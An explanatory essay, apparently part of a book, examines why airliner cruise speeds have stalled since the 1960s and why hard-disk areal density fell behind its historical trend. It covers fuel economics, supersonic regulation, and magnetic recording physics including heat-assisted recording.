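The Mach number is speed divided by the local speed of sound, which is about 1,060 km/h at cruising altitude. Concorde is the exception in the table. Since it retired in 2003, the fastest airliner in service has been slower than the fastest in 1976.

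The cruise speeds that airlines normally choose for ordinary jets have stayed roughly level since the Boeing 707. Mark Drela, a professor of aeronautics at MIT, thinks they have fallen. In the MIT School of Engineering's *Why hasn't commercial air travel gotten any faster since the 1960s?*, he compared cruise speeds of 480–510 knots (890–945 km/h) in 2009 with 525 knots (970 km/h) for the 707. But 525 knots was the 707's fast cruise, which used a lot of fuel. Its economical cruise was about 478 knots.

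Timetables exaggerate the slowdown. Slate reported in 2011 that a flight from Washington to Miami took 45 minutes longer than in 1973. Some of the increase came from more crowded skies, and some from airlines adding a few minutes to their schedules so that more flights would count as on time.

### Faster aircraft that were not airliners

The military flight speed record has also stalled. In July 1976 a US Air Force SR-71 reconnaissance aircraft reached 3,530 km/h, and no other crewed jet has officially flown faster. In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, Alexander credits the record to ramjets, engines that compress incoming air through forward motion alone, and says they reached their limit at about 3,500 km/h.

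Neither claim is quite right. The SR-71 had turbojets, which compress air with spinning blades. At top speed, ducts carried part of the air around the engine core and into the afterburner, where it burned much as in a ramjet, so the confusion is understandable. Ramjets can also go faster than 3,500 km/h. Lockheed's uncrewed X-7 test vehicle reached about 4,600 km/h with one in the 1950s. Alexander's other explanation, that nobody wanted to pay for anything better, is well supported. Satellites and missiles took over much of the work a faster crewed jet would have done.

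Vehicles in general kept getting faster. According to a story futurists often retell, planners at the US Air Force's research office in 1953 plotted the speeds of the fastest vehicles and extended the curve. It reached orbital speed, about 28,000 km/h, within roughly four years, which seemed absurd at the time. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik into orbit in October 1957.

A constant growth rate in aircraft speed would not have produced the planners' forecast. The fastest aircraft of 1953, the rocket-powered X-1A, flew at about 2,600 km/h, some 50 times as fast as the Wright brothers had flown in 1903. That is growth of 8% a year, and at that rate aircraft would have needed another thirty years to reach orbital speed. The planners' curve must have been getting steeper, or else it included uncrewed rockets.

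The forecast came true only for rockets. A prediction from the same curve of how fast airline passengers would cross the Atlantic would have been wrong by a factor of about thirty. Rockets can replace jet engines if performance is measured by the speed of the fastest vehicle, but not if it is measured by the speed of a vehicle that ordinary travellers can afford.

### The range equation and wave drag

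In level flight, an aircraft's lift $L$ equals its weight $W$, and the thrust of its engines equals its drag $D$. The engines must therefore supply a thrust of $W/(L/D)$. If they burn a weight $c$ of fuel per hour for each unit of thrust, the aircraft gets lighter at a rate of $cW/(L/D)$ while it covers a distance $V$ every hour. Adding up the distance as the weight falls from $W_0$ to $W_1$ gives the Breguet range equation:

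$$R = \frac{V}{c} \times \frac{L}{D} \times \ln\frac{W_0}{W_1}.$$

Speed is in the numerator, so flying faster isn't wasteful in itself. Slate calculates that flying 10% faster takes 21% more energy, using the simpler rule that drag rises with the square of speed. That is roughly true of an aircraft that speeds up without changing altitude. But designers can build a faster aircraft to fly higher, where the air is thinner, and keep the same ratio of lift to drag ($L/D$). Near Mach 1, however, $L/D$ falls sharply and $c$ rises.

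Air speeds up as it passes over the curved top of a wing, so some of it becomes supersonic while the aircraft is still below Mach 1. It slows down again through a shock wave, an abrupt jump in pressure that turns useful energy into heat and can make the air separate from the wing. The extra resistance is called wave drag. Engineers describe drag by a coefficient, which adjusts for the size of the wing and the pressure of the oncoming air. A common rule of thumb for the contribution of wave drag is

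$$\Delta C_D = 20\,(M - M_{crit})^4,$$

where $M$ is the Mach number and $M_{crit}$ is the Mach number at which wave drag begins.

Take an airliner with a lift coefficient of 0.5, a drag coefficient of 0.028 before wave drag, and an $M_{crit}$ of 0.80. If the engines burn the same amount of fuel per unit of thrust at every speed, the results are:

| Mach number | Added wave drag | $L/D$ | Range on the same fuel |
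|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0 | 17.9 | 100% |
| 0.85 | 0.0001 | 17.8 | 106% |
| 0.90 | 0.0020 | 16.7 | 105% |
| 0.95 | 0.0101 | 13.1 | 87% |

Up to about Mach 0.87, the gain in speed outweighs the loss in lift-to-drag ratio ($L/D$). Above that speed, the loss grows very quickly, and the aircraft's range at Mach 0.95 is about 18% shorter than at Mach 0.85. The first successful jet airliners already flew close to the best speed, so small improvements had little to offer.

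Designers can delay wave drag by sweeping the wings back, because the air then behaves roughly as if only the part of its motion at right angles to the wing mattered. With 35 degrees of sweep, an aircraft at Mach 0.85 has an effective Mach number of

$$0.85 \times \cos 35^\circ \approx 0.70.$$

An airliner that cruises at about Mach 0.72 does not need swept wings. Swept wings have to be larger and heavier, so slower aircraft are cheaper to build. Drela notes that the Boeing 707's wings were swept by 35 degrees and the newer 777's by 31.6 degrees.

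### Why modern engines favour lower speeds

A jet engine produces thrust by taking in air at the aircraft's speed $V$ and throwing it out at a higher speed $V_j$. Each kilogram of air contributes a thrust proportional to $V_j - V$, and the share of the jet's energy that goes into moving the aircraft is

$$\eta = \frac{2V}{V + V_j}.$$

A jet engine is more efficient when it pushes a lot of air gently than when it pushes a little air hard. The 707's first engines sent all their air through the hot core. High-bypass engines, which were introduced with the 747, have a large fan at the front that sends most of the air around the core. In the newest designs of 2009, up to 93% of the air went around the core, according to the MIT School of Engineering.

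Suppose an aircraft flies at 250 metres per second, or 900 km/h. By this formula, an old engine with a jet speed of 600 metres per second has an efficiency of 59%, and a high-bypass engine with a jet speed of 350 has an efficiency of 83%. If the aircraft flies 10% faster with the same jet speeds, the old engine loses 7% of its thrust per kilogram of air, because the difference between jet speed and aircraft speed falls from 350 to 325. The high-bypass engine loses 25%, because the difference falls from 100 to 75.

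To recover that thrust, the engine would have to either take in a third more air, which requires a bigger, heavier fan with more drag, or expel the air faster, which makes it less efficient. The engines behind much of the fall in fuel burned per seat since 1960 therefore also increased the extra fuel needed to fly faster.

### Fuel per seat on Concorde

MiGFlug's *Mach 2 to Mach 0.85* (2026) puts Concorde's fuel consumption at about 25,000 litres an hour. A litre of jet fuel weighs about 0.8 kilograms, and Concorde had 100 seats. At 2,180 km/h it therefore burned

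$$\frac{25{,}000 \times 0.8}{2{,}180 \times 100} \approx 0.092$$

kilograms of fuel per seat for every kilometre. The Airbus A320s that the American airline JetBlue was flying in 2008 burned about 0.019 kilograms, so Concorde used 4.8 times as much. This fits MiGFlug's own estimate of four to five times. The calculation is kind to Concorde, because its figure covers only the cruise, while the A320's includes take-off and climb.

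The range equation shows where the difference comes from. At Mach 2, Concorde's lift was only about 7.1 times its drag, and its engines burned about 1.2 kilograms of fuel an hour for each kilogram of thrust. Typical values for an A320 are 17 and 0.6. The two aircraft's values of $(V/c)(L/D)$ are then

$$\frac{2{,}180}{1.2} \times 7.1 \approx 12{,}900 \text{ km} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{830}{0.6} \times 17 \approx 23{,}500 \text{ km}.$$

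Concorde thus needed about 1.8 times as much fuel to carry each tonne of its own weight one kilometre. The rest of the gap came from its greater weight per passenger. Fully loaded, Concorde weighed 1.85 tonnes per seat at takeoff, about half of it fuel, while an A320 weighs about half a tonne per seat.

Concorde's prospects looked better when Britain and France agreed in 1962 to build it. Early 707 engines burned about 0.9 kilograms of fuel an hour per kilogram of thrust, and compared with a 707 using those engines, Concorde would have burned only about 1.3 times as much fuel per tonne. But high-bypass engines made subsonic airliners more efficient while Concorde was being developed, so it had to compete with an improved older technology, as the new lithography machines did.

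### Faster airliners that airlines turned down

In 1961, the American manufacturer Convair brought out a faster jet that could reach Mach 0.91, but it built only 37. Slate reports that few airlines wanted the jet, although fuel cost less than 50 cents a gallon. This doesn't prove that airlines had little interest in speed, because the aircraft was small and at first fell short of the speed and range that Convair had promised.

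Concorde carried its first passengers in 1976 and halved the usual flight time between New York and London, according to National Geographic's *Supersonic Flight Didn’t End With Concorde. It’s (Quietly) Coming Back* (2026). Airlines had taken options on more than 70 in the late 1960s, but the manufacturers built 20, including prototypes, and only British Airways and Air France bought them. One crashed near Paris in July 2000, killing 113 people, and demand for expensive transatlantic seats collapsed after the attacks of September 2001. Both airlines retired their fleets in 2003.

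The Soviet Union's Tupolev Tu-144 was also supersonic, but it carried passengers for only about seven months. Concorde reached the second of the three grades of availability, because airlines could buy it and fly it safely enough for a quarter of a century, but it was never competitive at scale.

The US government paid most of the development costs of Boeing's 2707, an airliner meant to carry up to 300 people at nearly three times the speed of sound. Congress cut off the money in 1971, and Boeing cancelled the project before finishing a prototype.

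In March 2001 Boeing announced the Sonic Cruiser, which would carry 200–250 passengers at Mach 0.95 to 0.98. On a 10,000-kilometre flight, Mach 0.98 would save about an hour and a half compared with Mach 0.85. Boeing also showed airlines a design that would fly at ordinary speed and use the same new engines and lightweight materials to burn about 20% less fuel than the jets it replaced. The airlines preferred the fuel savings, so Boeing dropped the Sonic Cruiser in December 2002 and built the slower design, which became the 787.

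### Fuel, fares and the ban on supersonic flight

Drela and Slate both name fuel as the main reason airliners haven't become faster. According to Slate, fuel made up about 35% of the cost of a flight in 2011 and staff about 30%. A faster flight saves on wages because the crew works fewer hours, but the savings don't cover the extra fuel.

High fuel prices can't be the whole explanation, because cruise speed stopped rising in the 1960s, when fuel was cheap. Airlines could also sell faster flights despite the extra fuel cost if passengers were willing to pay enough for the time saved.

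Most passengers will pay only a modest amount to save an hour. Concorde tickets eventually cost $20,000 in 2016 dollars, according to Boom Supersonic's *Why hasn’t airline travel gotten any faster since the 1960s?*. Suppose this bought a return trip, and business class on a slower aircraft cost $6,000. The passenger would pay an extra $14,000 to save seven hours, or $2,000 an hour. Few people will pay that much regularly, even if they can afford it.

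Time on the ground further reduces the value of speed. If a passenger spends seven hours in the air and four getting to, through and from airports, doubling the aircraft's speed shortens the journey from 11 hours to 7.5, making it only about 1.5 times as fast. This is Amdahl's law again, because a faster aircraft doesn't shorten the time on the ground. Slower flight is easy to tolerate for the same reason. Cutting the cruise speed of a Boeing 737 by 8% adds about a minute and a half to a 600-kilometre flight and 22 minutes to one of 4,000 kilometres.

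Boom Supersonic, an American company that wants to sell a supersonic airliner, puts much more weight on regulation. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) banned civil supersonic flight over the United States in 1973 because of the sonic boom, the thunder-like noise people hear when an aircraft's shock waves reach the ground. Boom grants that Concorde had "unworkable airline economics" and that the 2707 would have been worse. It argues that supersonic travel should have begun with small business jets, whose owners pay well to save time. But business jets fly 75% of their miles over land, so the ban removed most of the reason to buy a faster one, and manufacturers never built a first generation that could have funded a second.

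This is a serious argument, and it fits the way many technologies have developed, with rich customers buying the early, expensive versions. But Boom Supersonic has an obvious interest in the conclusion, since it was asking regulators to lift the ban while telling investors that the old obstacles had gone. MIT School of Engineering quotes Drela calling the sonic boom "pretty much a show-stopper for supersonic transports".

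The dates fit Boom's account poorly. Congress stopped funding the 2707 two years before the ban. Pan Am and TWA gave up their options on Concorde in January 1973, a few weeks before the FAA issued its rule, and Pan Am complained of the aircraft's short range, small payload and high running costs. The FAA had proposed a ban in 1970, so airlines knew one was likely, and that may have influenced them. But the ban never applied over the oceans, where Concorde had some of the world's richest routes almost to itself, and still only two airlines bought it.

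Boom also claims there is a market for more than 1,000 small supersonic airliners even without supersonic flights over land. If so, the ban on those flights can't be what has kept such aircraft from being profitable. Boom instead says the technology for them wasn't ready until recently.

The company also suspects that the United States banned supersonic flight to protect its own manufacturers from Concorde, since a government worried about noise would have limited noise, not speed. But when the FAA proposed the ban, Boeing was still working on the 2707, which the ban would have hurt as well. The government had also tested public tolerance of sonic booms in 1964 by flying supersonic aircraft over Oklahoma City several times a day for six months. About a quarter of the residents surveyed said they could not learn to live with the booms. The FAA's *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026)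 explains that the government chose a speed limit because in 1973 researchers couldn't identify an acceptable level of boom, and the technology to monitor and control booms was too limited.

The Sonic Cruiser is the clearest test of whether airlines wanted more speed, because it would have stayed below the speed of sound, made no sonic boom and faced no bans. Boeing simultaneously offered airlines a faster plane and one that burned less fuel, and they chose the one that burned less fuel. Many airlines were losing money after the 2001 attacks when they made that choice, but neither Boeing nor Airbus revived the idea in the two decades of growth that followed.

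Cost and the demand for low fares therefore probably explain most of the stall. They account for the lack of progress between Mach 0.85 and Mach 1, where no ban applied, and for Concorde's failure over the Atlantic. The ban probably prevented, or at least delayed, a supersonic business jet. Nobody can say with much confidence whether such jets would have led to affordable supersonic airliners.

### New rules for flight over land

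On 6 June 2025 President Trump ordered the FAA to repeal the ban on civil supersonic flight over land within 180 days and replace it with an interim noise limit (DLA Piper, 2026). That deadline passed in December 2025. The FAA announced a proposed rule on 30 June 2026 and took comments until 17 August.

Under the proposal, a supersonic aircraft could fly over the United States if its boom raised the air pressure at the ground by no more than 0.11 pounds per square foot. Concorde's boom measured about 2 pounds per square foot, roughly 18 times the limit. The operator would have to use measurement, modelling or another approved method to show the FAA that the aircraft could stay within the limit.

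For now, the practical way to do this is a technique called Mach cutoff. Sound travels faster in warm air than in cold, and air is usually warmer near the ground. As a shock wave descends into warmer air it bends upwards, and if the aircraft isn't flying too fast, the wave turns back before it reaches the surface. In still air, this works as long as the aircraft flies more slowly than sound travels at ground level. The speed of sound is about 340 metres per second on a 15 °C day and 295 at cruising height, so the highest usable Mach number is about

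$$\frac{340}{295} \approx 1.15.$$

Wind and temperature shift the limit from day to day. Boom demonstrated the technique with a small test aircraft, the XB-1, in February 2025.

Mach 1.15 is about 35% faster than today's airliners, a useful gain but well short of Concorde's speed. It is also bad for fuel economy, because the drag coefficient usually peaks just above Mach 1. Ending the ban would therefore allow supersonic flight over land mainly at speeds where the case for it is weakest.

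The proposal doesn't allow louder booms from aircraft shaped to soften them, because the FAA wants more research first. The International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency that sets aviation standards, doesn't expect to finish a standard for such aircraft until 2031. Supersonic airliners also need rules on take-off and landing noise, which the FAA plans to write separately. The agency doesn't expect any manufacturer to apply for approval of a new design based on the first rule alone. AVweb's *FAA Proposes New Rules For Civil Supersonic Flight* reports that the FAA hopes to finalise both rules by mid-2027.

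A bill with the same aim had passed the House of Representatives by early June 2026, according to Tech Times' *NASA X-59 Supersonic Flight Imminent as Congress Moves to Lift 53-Year Ban* (2026). It still wasn't law when the law firm Greenberg Traurig wrote *FAA Proposes New Framework for Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026) that summer.

The FAA's economists can't say how much demand the ban has been holding back. They count two manufacturers actively developing supersonic passenger aircraft, and they list the number of routes, the number of seats and the price per seat as unknowns. Since 1973 the agency has issued only four special permits for civil supersonic flights, all for testing. So few permits might mean that the ban discouraged companies from trying, or that few companies expected supersonic flight to be profitable.

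### The X-59 and Overture

NASA is working on a quieter sonic boom, which the FAA isn't yet ready to allow. An ordinary supersonic aircraft produces shock waves along its whole length, and on the way down these merge into two strong ones, which people hear as a boom. NASA's X-59, a research aircraft built by Lockheed Martin, has a long, thin shape meant to keep the waves apart, so that people on the ground hear a soft thump.

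NASA's X-59 first flew on 28 October 2025 and first went supersonic on 5 June 2026 (Hatfield, *NASA's X-59 Aircraft Flies Supersonic for First Time*, 2026). Within a year of its first flight, it had made more than 40 flights and reached Mach 1.53 (AIN, *X-59 Heads to Florida as NASA Marks One-year First-flight Anniversary*, 2026).

NASA does not yet know how loud the X-59 is on the ground. GeekRadar's *NASA now owns the X-59* (2026) explains that when the aircraft reached its planned test conditions, Mach 1.4 at 55,000 feet, the boom from an F-15 flying alongside masked the X-59's sound. NASA took ownership of the aircraft on 18 November 2026 and will next measure its noise over a test range in California. It will then fly the X-59 over several American towns and ask residents what they heard. Regulators will use the answers to decide how much noise is acceptable. If the tests succeed, they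 will remove an objection to supersonic airliners but will not reduce the costs of flying them.

Boom's planned airliner, Overture, is meant to be cheaper to fly than Concorde. It would carry 60–80 passengers at Mach 1.7, or about 1,800 km/h. It would not use afterburners, which burn a lot of fuel and which Concorde needed to take off and accelerate past the speed of sound. Modern materials should also make it lighter. United Airlines, American Airlines and Japan Airlines have placed orders, and Boom says airlines could make a profit on it at business-class fares.

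Boom Supersonic has promised passenger flights on its Overture by 2029, but United's chief executive, Scott Kirby, no longer believes it will meet that date. "It's not going to happen in '29," he said in an interview released on 28 October 2026, quoted in EconoTimes' *United CEO Says Boom Supersonic’s Overture Will Miss Its 2029 Target* (2026).

Boom has flown the one-seat XB-1 but has not yet built an Overture, and it has only begun to test the airliner's engine. It briefly ran the engine's core for the first time on 21 November 2026, according to InternetUA's *Надзвукові пасажирські польоти можуть повернутися* (2026). The same core will drive a 42-megawatt turbine that generates electricity for data centres, which Boom plans to bring to market before the aircraft engine. Turbine sales could help pay for the airliner, but they could also draw the company away from it. Slashdot's *Supersonic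 Airliner In Doubt As Company Shifts to Powering AI Data Centers* (2026) relays growing doubts about whether Overture will arrive on time. Airlines no longer offer the three-and-a-half-hour Atlantic crossing that was available in 1976.

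## Why hard-disk areal density fell behind its trend

Buyers of hard disks have always wanted more data on each disk because it makes storage cheaper. Areal density, the number of bits on a square inch of disk surface, grew by about 40% a year for almost six decades. Growth then fell to 10% a year or less for about a decade. Engineers already had a substitute in mind, heat-assisted magnetic recording (HAMR). It uses a laser to briefly heat the spot where the drive is writing. Seagate, one of the three remaining makers of hard disks, began work on HAMR in the late 1990s but didn't sell it in volume until 2024.

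The densest drives on sale in late 2026 hold about 2.2 terabits (trillion bits) per square inch. If density had kept growing 40% a year from 1 terabit in 2014, it would now be about 57 terabits.

### From 2,000 bits to a trillion

A hard disk stores bits as magnetised patches along circular tracks, so its areal density is the number of bits per inch of track multiplied by the number of tracks per inch. IBM's first disk drive, the RAMAC of 1956, had 100 bits per inch and 20 tracks per inch, or 2,000 bits per square inch. IBM's 3330 of 1971 had 4,040 bits per inch and 192 tracks per inch, or about 780,000 bits per square inch, according to the Computer History Museum's *HDD areal density reaches 1 terabit/sq. in.* Seagate reached 1 terabit per square inch in April 2014, and Toshiba matched it the next year.

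The growth rate varied widely around this average. The first three rates below come from the museum, the next two from a chart by Bertero in *Evolution of Perpendicular Magnetic Recording Media and Upcoming Challenges* (2011), and the last from IEEE Spectrum's *Lasers vs. Microwaves* (2019).

| Period | Growth a year | New technology |
|---|---|---|
| 1956–1971 | 50% | Smaller versions of the same parts |
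| 1971–1991 | about 25% | Thin-film heads and disks |
| 1991 to late 1990s | 60% | Magnetoresistive read heads |
| Late 1990s to early 2000s | up to 100% | Giant magnetoresistive heads |
| From 2005 | about 40% | Perpendicular recording |
| Late 2010s | about 10% | None in volume |

Much of the early progress came from a scaling rule like Dennard's. In their 2000 review for IBM, *The future of magnetic data storage technology*, Thompson and Best explain that halving every dimension of the head, the magnetic layer and the gap between them quadruples the density. Everything still works as before, provided the materials behave the same way at the smaller size. They wrote that an engineer from the RAMAC project would have had no trouble understanding a drive made 44 years later.

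Some parts did reach their limits, and engineers replaced them. Early read heads were wire coils in which each passing bit induced a small voltage, and smaller bits gave weaker signals. Thin-film heads, built in layers like a chip, could be much smaller than wire-wound ones. Magnetoresistive heads, which IBM introduced in 1991, sense bits through changes in electrical resistance, so they can read much weaker signals. Giant magnetoresistive heads are even more sensitive.

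Thompson and Best also attributed the rapid growth in areal density to competition. Independent suppliers of heads and disks had emerged in the 1990s, and IBM had chosen to compete mainly through better technology. Thompson and Best warned that the resulting growth, a factor of ten every five years, might be faster than a normal market would sustain.

Perpendicular recording is the clearest case of a substitute arriving on time. It magnetises bits upright instead of flat along the track, as older drives did. This permits a stronger write field and a thicker magnetic layer. Researchers had tried it since the industry's earliest years, but in 2000 it was still only about as good as the old method. Any company that paused to switch would have fallen behind while its rivals doubled density every eighteen months.

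Thompson and Best expected the old method to reach its limit, 100–200 gigabits (billion bits) per square inch, in less than five years. They hoped for a twofold to fourfold gain from perpendicular recording. Perpendicular drives went on sale in 2005 and eventually reached about 1,200 gigabits per square inch, at least six times the limit expected for the old method.

Engineers had good reason to distrust forecasts of a limit. Earlier ones had put the maximum density at 2, 7 and 130 megabits per square inch, and by 2000 the best drives held nearly a hundred times the highest of these. Thompson and Best called such attempts "dismal failures", but forecast that growth would slow substantially somewhere between ten and a hundred times the density of the day, or between 100 gigabits and 1 terabit per square inch. Their forecast was about right, and in 2011 Bertero, of Western Digital, wrote "Are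 we slowing down?" beside the top of his chart.

### Why the grains can't shrink

The magnetic layer of a disk consists of tiny grains, each of which acts as a small magnet. A drive writes a bit by magnetizing a cluster of grains in the same direction. The grains are randomly arranged, so the edge of each cluster is ragged, which causes noise when the drive reads the bit. Engineers can pack bits more closely by shrinking the grains or by using fewer grains per bit, but using fewer grains increases the noise.

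After 2005, disk makers increased density mostly by using fewer grains per bit. Bertero gives about 90 grains per bit at 100 gigabits per square inch, 40 at 250, 20 at 500 and 11 at 800. Dividing the area of a bit by these numbers gives nearly the same grain size each time, a little over 8 nanometres across. With only about ten grains in each bit, that number could hardly fall further, so more progress required smaller grains.

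Small grains lose their direction because of heat. A grain's magnetisation prefers to lie along one axis and needs energy to swing round to the opposite direction. That energy is roughly $KV$, where $K$ measures how strongly the material resists flipping and $V$ is the grain's volume. Random thermal motion has a typical energy of $kT$, Boltzmann's constant times the absolute temperature. The average time before a grain flips by itself is about

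$$t = \frac{1}{f_0}\,e^{KV/kT},$$

where $f_0$ is the number of chances to flip per second. Taking Bertero's value of $10^{11}$ gives:

| $KV/kT$ | Average time before a grain flips |
|---|---|
| 60 | 36 million years |
| 40 | 27 days |
| 15 | 33 microseconds |

Designers usually require a ratio of about 60, and Bertero used 70 in his calculations. These high ratios allow for variation in grain size. In a disk whose average grain has a ratio of 60, a grain with two-thirds of the average volume has a ratio of 40 and keeps its magnetization for less than a month. Magnetic fields from neighbouring bits can shorten that time further.

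Suppose engineers halve the width of the grains and keep the layer equally thick. Each grain's volume falls to a quarter, so the ratio falls from 60 to 15 and the data vanish almost at once. To restore the ratio, they need a material with four times the $K$, such as an alloy of iron and platinum. But if the grains are otherwise equally magnetic, the field needed to flip them also rises fourfold, and the write head can't supply it. Western Digital's *The HAMR Future* explains that heads already use the materials that produce the strongest fields. A narrower track also requires a smaller head, which generally produces a weaker field.

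Grains therefore can't be small, stable and writable all at once, a problem known as the recording trilemma. Disk engineers eased it by building each grain from layers of different materials, so that a soft layer flips first and helps the hard layer beneath it to flip. The number of magnetic layers grew from two in 2005 to seven or eight by 2010. Bertero reports that designers used the added layers to make writing easier rather than to shrink the grains.

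He put the limit of conventional perpendicular recording at 1–1.5 terabits per square inch. The Computer History Museum's *Heat assisted magnetic recording (HAMR) finally arrives* says the method had nearly reached its limit in 2023, at about 1.2 terabits per square inch.

### Writing with heat

HAMR avoids the trilemma by making the grains easy to flip only while the drive is writing. Every magnetic material has a Curie temperature, above which it is only weakly magnetic, and its resistance to flipping drops as it approaches that temperature. A laser heats the spot and an ordinary write head sets the grains' magnetic direction. The spot then cools in less than a nanosecond, which makes the grains stable again.

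In 1954, engineers at RCA filed a patent on recording with heat and a magnetic field, the idea behind heat-assisted magnetic recording (HAMR). Seagate took it up in the late 1990s, showed a prototype in 2012 and announced in October 2017 that it would have HAMR drives on the market by 2020. It displayed the technology at a trade show in January 2019, but according to the museum, selected customers did not receive the first test samples until 2022. Volume products followed in 2024. A Seagate statement reprinted by TechPowerUp describes shipping drives of up to 32 terabytes in volume to one leading cloud company.

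The arithmetic of stacked S-curves shows how late this was. If a new technology raises the ceiling tenfold, keeping growth at 40% a year requires the next one after

$$T = \frac{\ln 10}{\ln 1.4} \approx 6.8 \text{ years}.$$

Perpendicular recording arrived in 2005, so heat-assisted magnetic recording (HAMR) was due in about 2012. That year, Seagate's chief executive demonstrated it to financial analysts. According to IEEE Spectrum, the company sent ten drives and an engineer to swap them during the presentation, because the drives lasted about ten hours on average and some lasted only ten minutes.

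The failures were in the part that focuses the heat. Ordinary lenses can't narrow a laser beam enough to heat a single bit without disturbing its neighbours, so Seagate's engineers directed the light onto a metal plate 200 nanometres across with a short peg on one side, which they called the lollipop. The light sets electrons in the plate moving, and the peg delivers their energy to a tiny area of the disk. In early versions the gold peg melted, sometimes before the drive had written half a track. Seagate switched to another material, made the lollipop thicker and redesigned the head to carry away excess heat. By 2019 it had built more than 50,000 drives and said that a head could write petabytes (thousands of terabytes) before failing.

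Heat still limits how much laser power the method can use. More power gives a cleaner signal but wears out the head faster, according to Goode, Wood and colleagues in *Pushing the Limits of Areal Density*. They found that at lower power a drive fits slightly fewer bits along each track but can place the tracks closer together. With error-correcting codes adjusted to suit, overall density rises and the head lasts longer.

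The disks were just as hard to make. The iron-platinum alloy strongly resists flipping only after its atoms form a regular pattern. This requires high temperatures during manufacturing, which make it difficult to keep the grains small and even. Uneven grains also do more harm in HAMR than in conventional recording. As a spot cools, a small grain's magnetization can still flip at temperatures where a large grain's is already fixed. The small grain's magnetization therefore becomes fixed later, at a slightly different position relative to the head, which blurs the edge of the bit. Bertero concluded that smaller grains would bring little benefit unless manufacturers also made them much more uniform.

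HAMR required new glass disks, new heads and many other changes inside the drive. Tom's Hardware attributes Seagate's slow progress to these changes. The extra parts also add cost, since a Western Digital HAMR drive needs 11 glass disks and a laser in each of its 22 heads. Western Digital argues that HAMR is worthwhile only at 40 terabytes and above, where the added capacity outweighs the cost and the risk of failure.

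### Microwaves and patterned disks

Western Digital at first backed a different method, microwave-assisted recording. A device in the head called a spin-torque oscillator emits microwaves at the natural frequency of the grains, about 15–20 gigahertz. This makes the grains wobble, so a weaker magnetic field can flip them. Bertero put the reduction in the required field at 30–40%. The method needed no laser and could use a version of existing disks, so it looked less risky than HAMR.

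In October 2017 Western Digital promised microwave-assisted drives for 2019 and 40-terabyte versions by 2025. Steve Hwang, a Seagate vice president, told IEEE Spectrum that the method would raise density for "just one more generation or, maybe two". Jian-Gang Zhu of Carnegie Mellon University, whose theoretical work the method is based on, calculated that it could support four or five times the capacity of drives at the time.

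Hwang's forecast looks closer so far. Western Digital turned to a simpler technique called ePMR, which passes an electric current through the write head. Toshiba did adopt microwaves, but its newest drives, which it began sampling in March, hold at most 34 terabytes on 11 disks, even with overlapping tracks (Toshiba 2026). Funding may explain some of the difference. Zhu estimated in 2019 that companies had spent more than $2 billion on HAMR and only $100 million on microwaves.

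Bit-patterned disks would address the noise problem directly. If manufacturers fixed the position of every grain, one grain could hold a whole bit and be large enough to stay stable. Thompson and Best estimated that this would multiply density by ten. They explained that nobody was doing it because printing each disk with chipmaking methods cost too much, and researchers had yet to show that they could stamp the pattern from a master copy. In slides from 2026, Seagate still lists the lack of a low-cost process as the obstacle. Khan (2025) writes in *SMR and HAMR Advancing HDD Areal Density* that combining patterned disks with HAMR could take density above 10 terabits per square inch.

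HAMR was therefore the only one of the three that both offered a large gain and could plausibly be manufactured. Counting the candidates overstates how many options the industry had, as it does for the successors to silicon.

### Bigger drives without much denser disks

Customers hardly noticed the stall at first because drive capacity kept growing. The largest drives held 10 terabytes in 2016 and 20 terabytes in 2021, while Tom's Hardware reported that areal density stayed near 1.1 terabits per square inch. Drive makers stopped advertising their density records, much as chipmakers had stopped advertising clock speeds.

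Drive makers focused mostly on adding disks. They filled their drives with helium, which is less dense than air and causes less drag and vibration, so the disks could be thinner and sit closer together. The largest drives went from seven disks to nine or ten. Western Digital and Toshiba now use 11, and Western Digital plans 12 and eventually 14.

Extra disks explain only part of the doubling. Going from seven disks to ten adds 43%, so each disk must also have held about 40% more in 2021 than in 2016. Slightly larger disks explain some of this increase. The rest probably came from big drives reaching a density that smaller ones already had, since Toshiba's terabit disk of 2015 was for a 2.5-inch drive. The density of the largest drives therefore rose by several per cent a year, while the record for all drives barely rose.

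Adding disks is also a limited substitute for higher density. Each extra disk needs two more heads, so cost rises with capacity, and a standard drive has room for only a limited number of disks. Going from seven disks to 11 in the ten years to 2026 increased capacity by less than 5% a year.

Shingled recording raises density by overlapping tracks. A write head has to be fairly wide to produce a strong field, but a read head can be narrower. Each new track covers part of the previous one, like shingles on a roof, and leaves a strip just wide enough to read. Khan cites a geometrical model in which tracks 70 nanometres wide overlap so that only 10–20 nanometres of each remain exposed, compared with a spacing of 30 nanometres for conventional tracks. The model gives a density gain of 2.25 to 2.5 times.

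Real drives gain much less from overlapping tracks. Western Digital's ePMR drives hold 30 terabytes with conventional tracks and 40 with overlapping ones, a third more. Overlapping tracks are slow to rewrite because changing one damages the next. The drive has to rewrite a whole band of tracks, so a change of 4 kilobytes can require writing 64 megabytes, about 16,000 times as much. These drives suit cloud companies that write large files once and rarely alter them, but they suit many other uses poorly.

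These techniques helped conventional recording keep up with HAMR, as improved masks had helped older lithography machines. The industry once expected conventional recording to stop at about 36 terabytes per drive, according to NAND Research's *Research Note* (2026). Western Digital is selling 40-terabyte drives without HAMR and plans to reach 60. Tom's Hardware's *Seagate begins shipping 44TB hard drives with HAMR tech to data centers* suggests Seagate publicised its 44-terabyte drive early because of this competition.

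### Fewer makers and cheaper flash

The industry had also become much more concentrated. In 2011 and 2012 Seagate bought Samsung's disk business and Western Digital bought Hitachi's, which left only those two and Toshiba. If Thompson and Best were right that strong competition had pushed growth above its normal rate in the 1990s, growth should have slowed with only three companies left. A company with few rivals can more easily wait until a risky technology is ready, and Western Digital openly chose to do so.

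But industry concentration is a weak explanation for the stall. Bertero was already asking about a slowdown before the mergers were complete, and he had identified the physical limit behind it. The two largest companies then competed publicly to replace conventional recording. When Western Digital announced its microwave drives, Seagate's researchers rechecked all their assumptions to see whether HAMR was still the better choice. More rivals might have brought other ideas, but they would also have had to solve the problem of the peg melting.

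Competition from flash memory left disk makers with less revenue to spend on research. Flash kept getting cheaper as makers stacked its cells in more layers. Flash drives also have no moving parts and respond at least a hundred times as fast as hard disks, so they replaced hard disks in most laptops, and disk makers sold fewer drives each year. Mellor (2026), in *Seagate HAMRing customers*, gives Seagate's revenue as $14.9 billion in 2012 and $12.2 billion in its 2026 financial year. The 2026 figure was up 34% from the year before, which implies revenue of about $9 billion in 2025.

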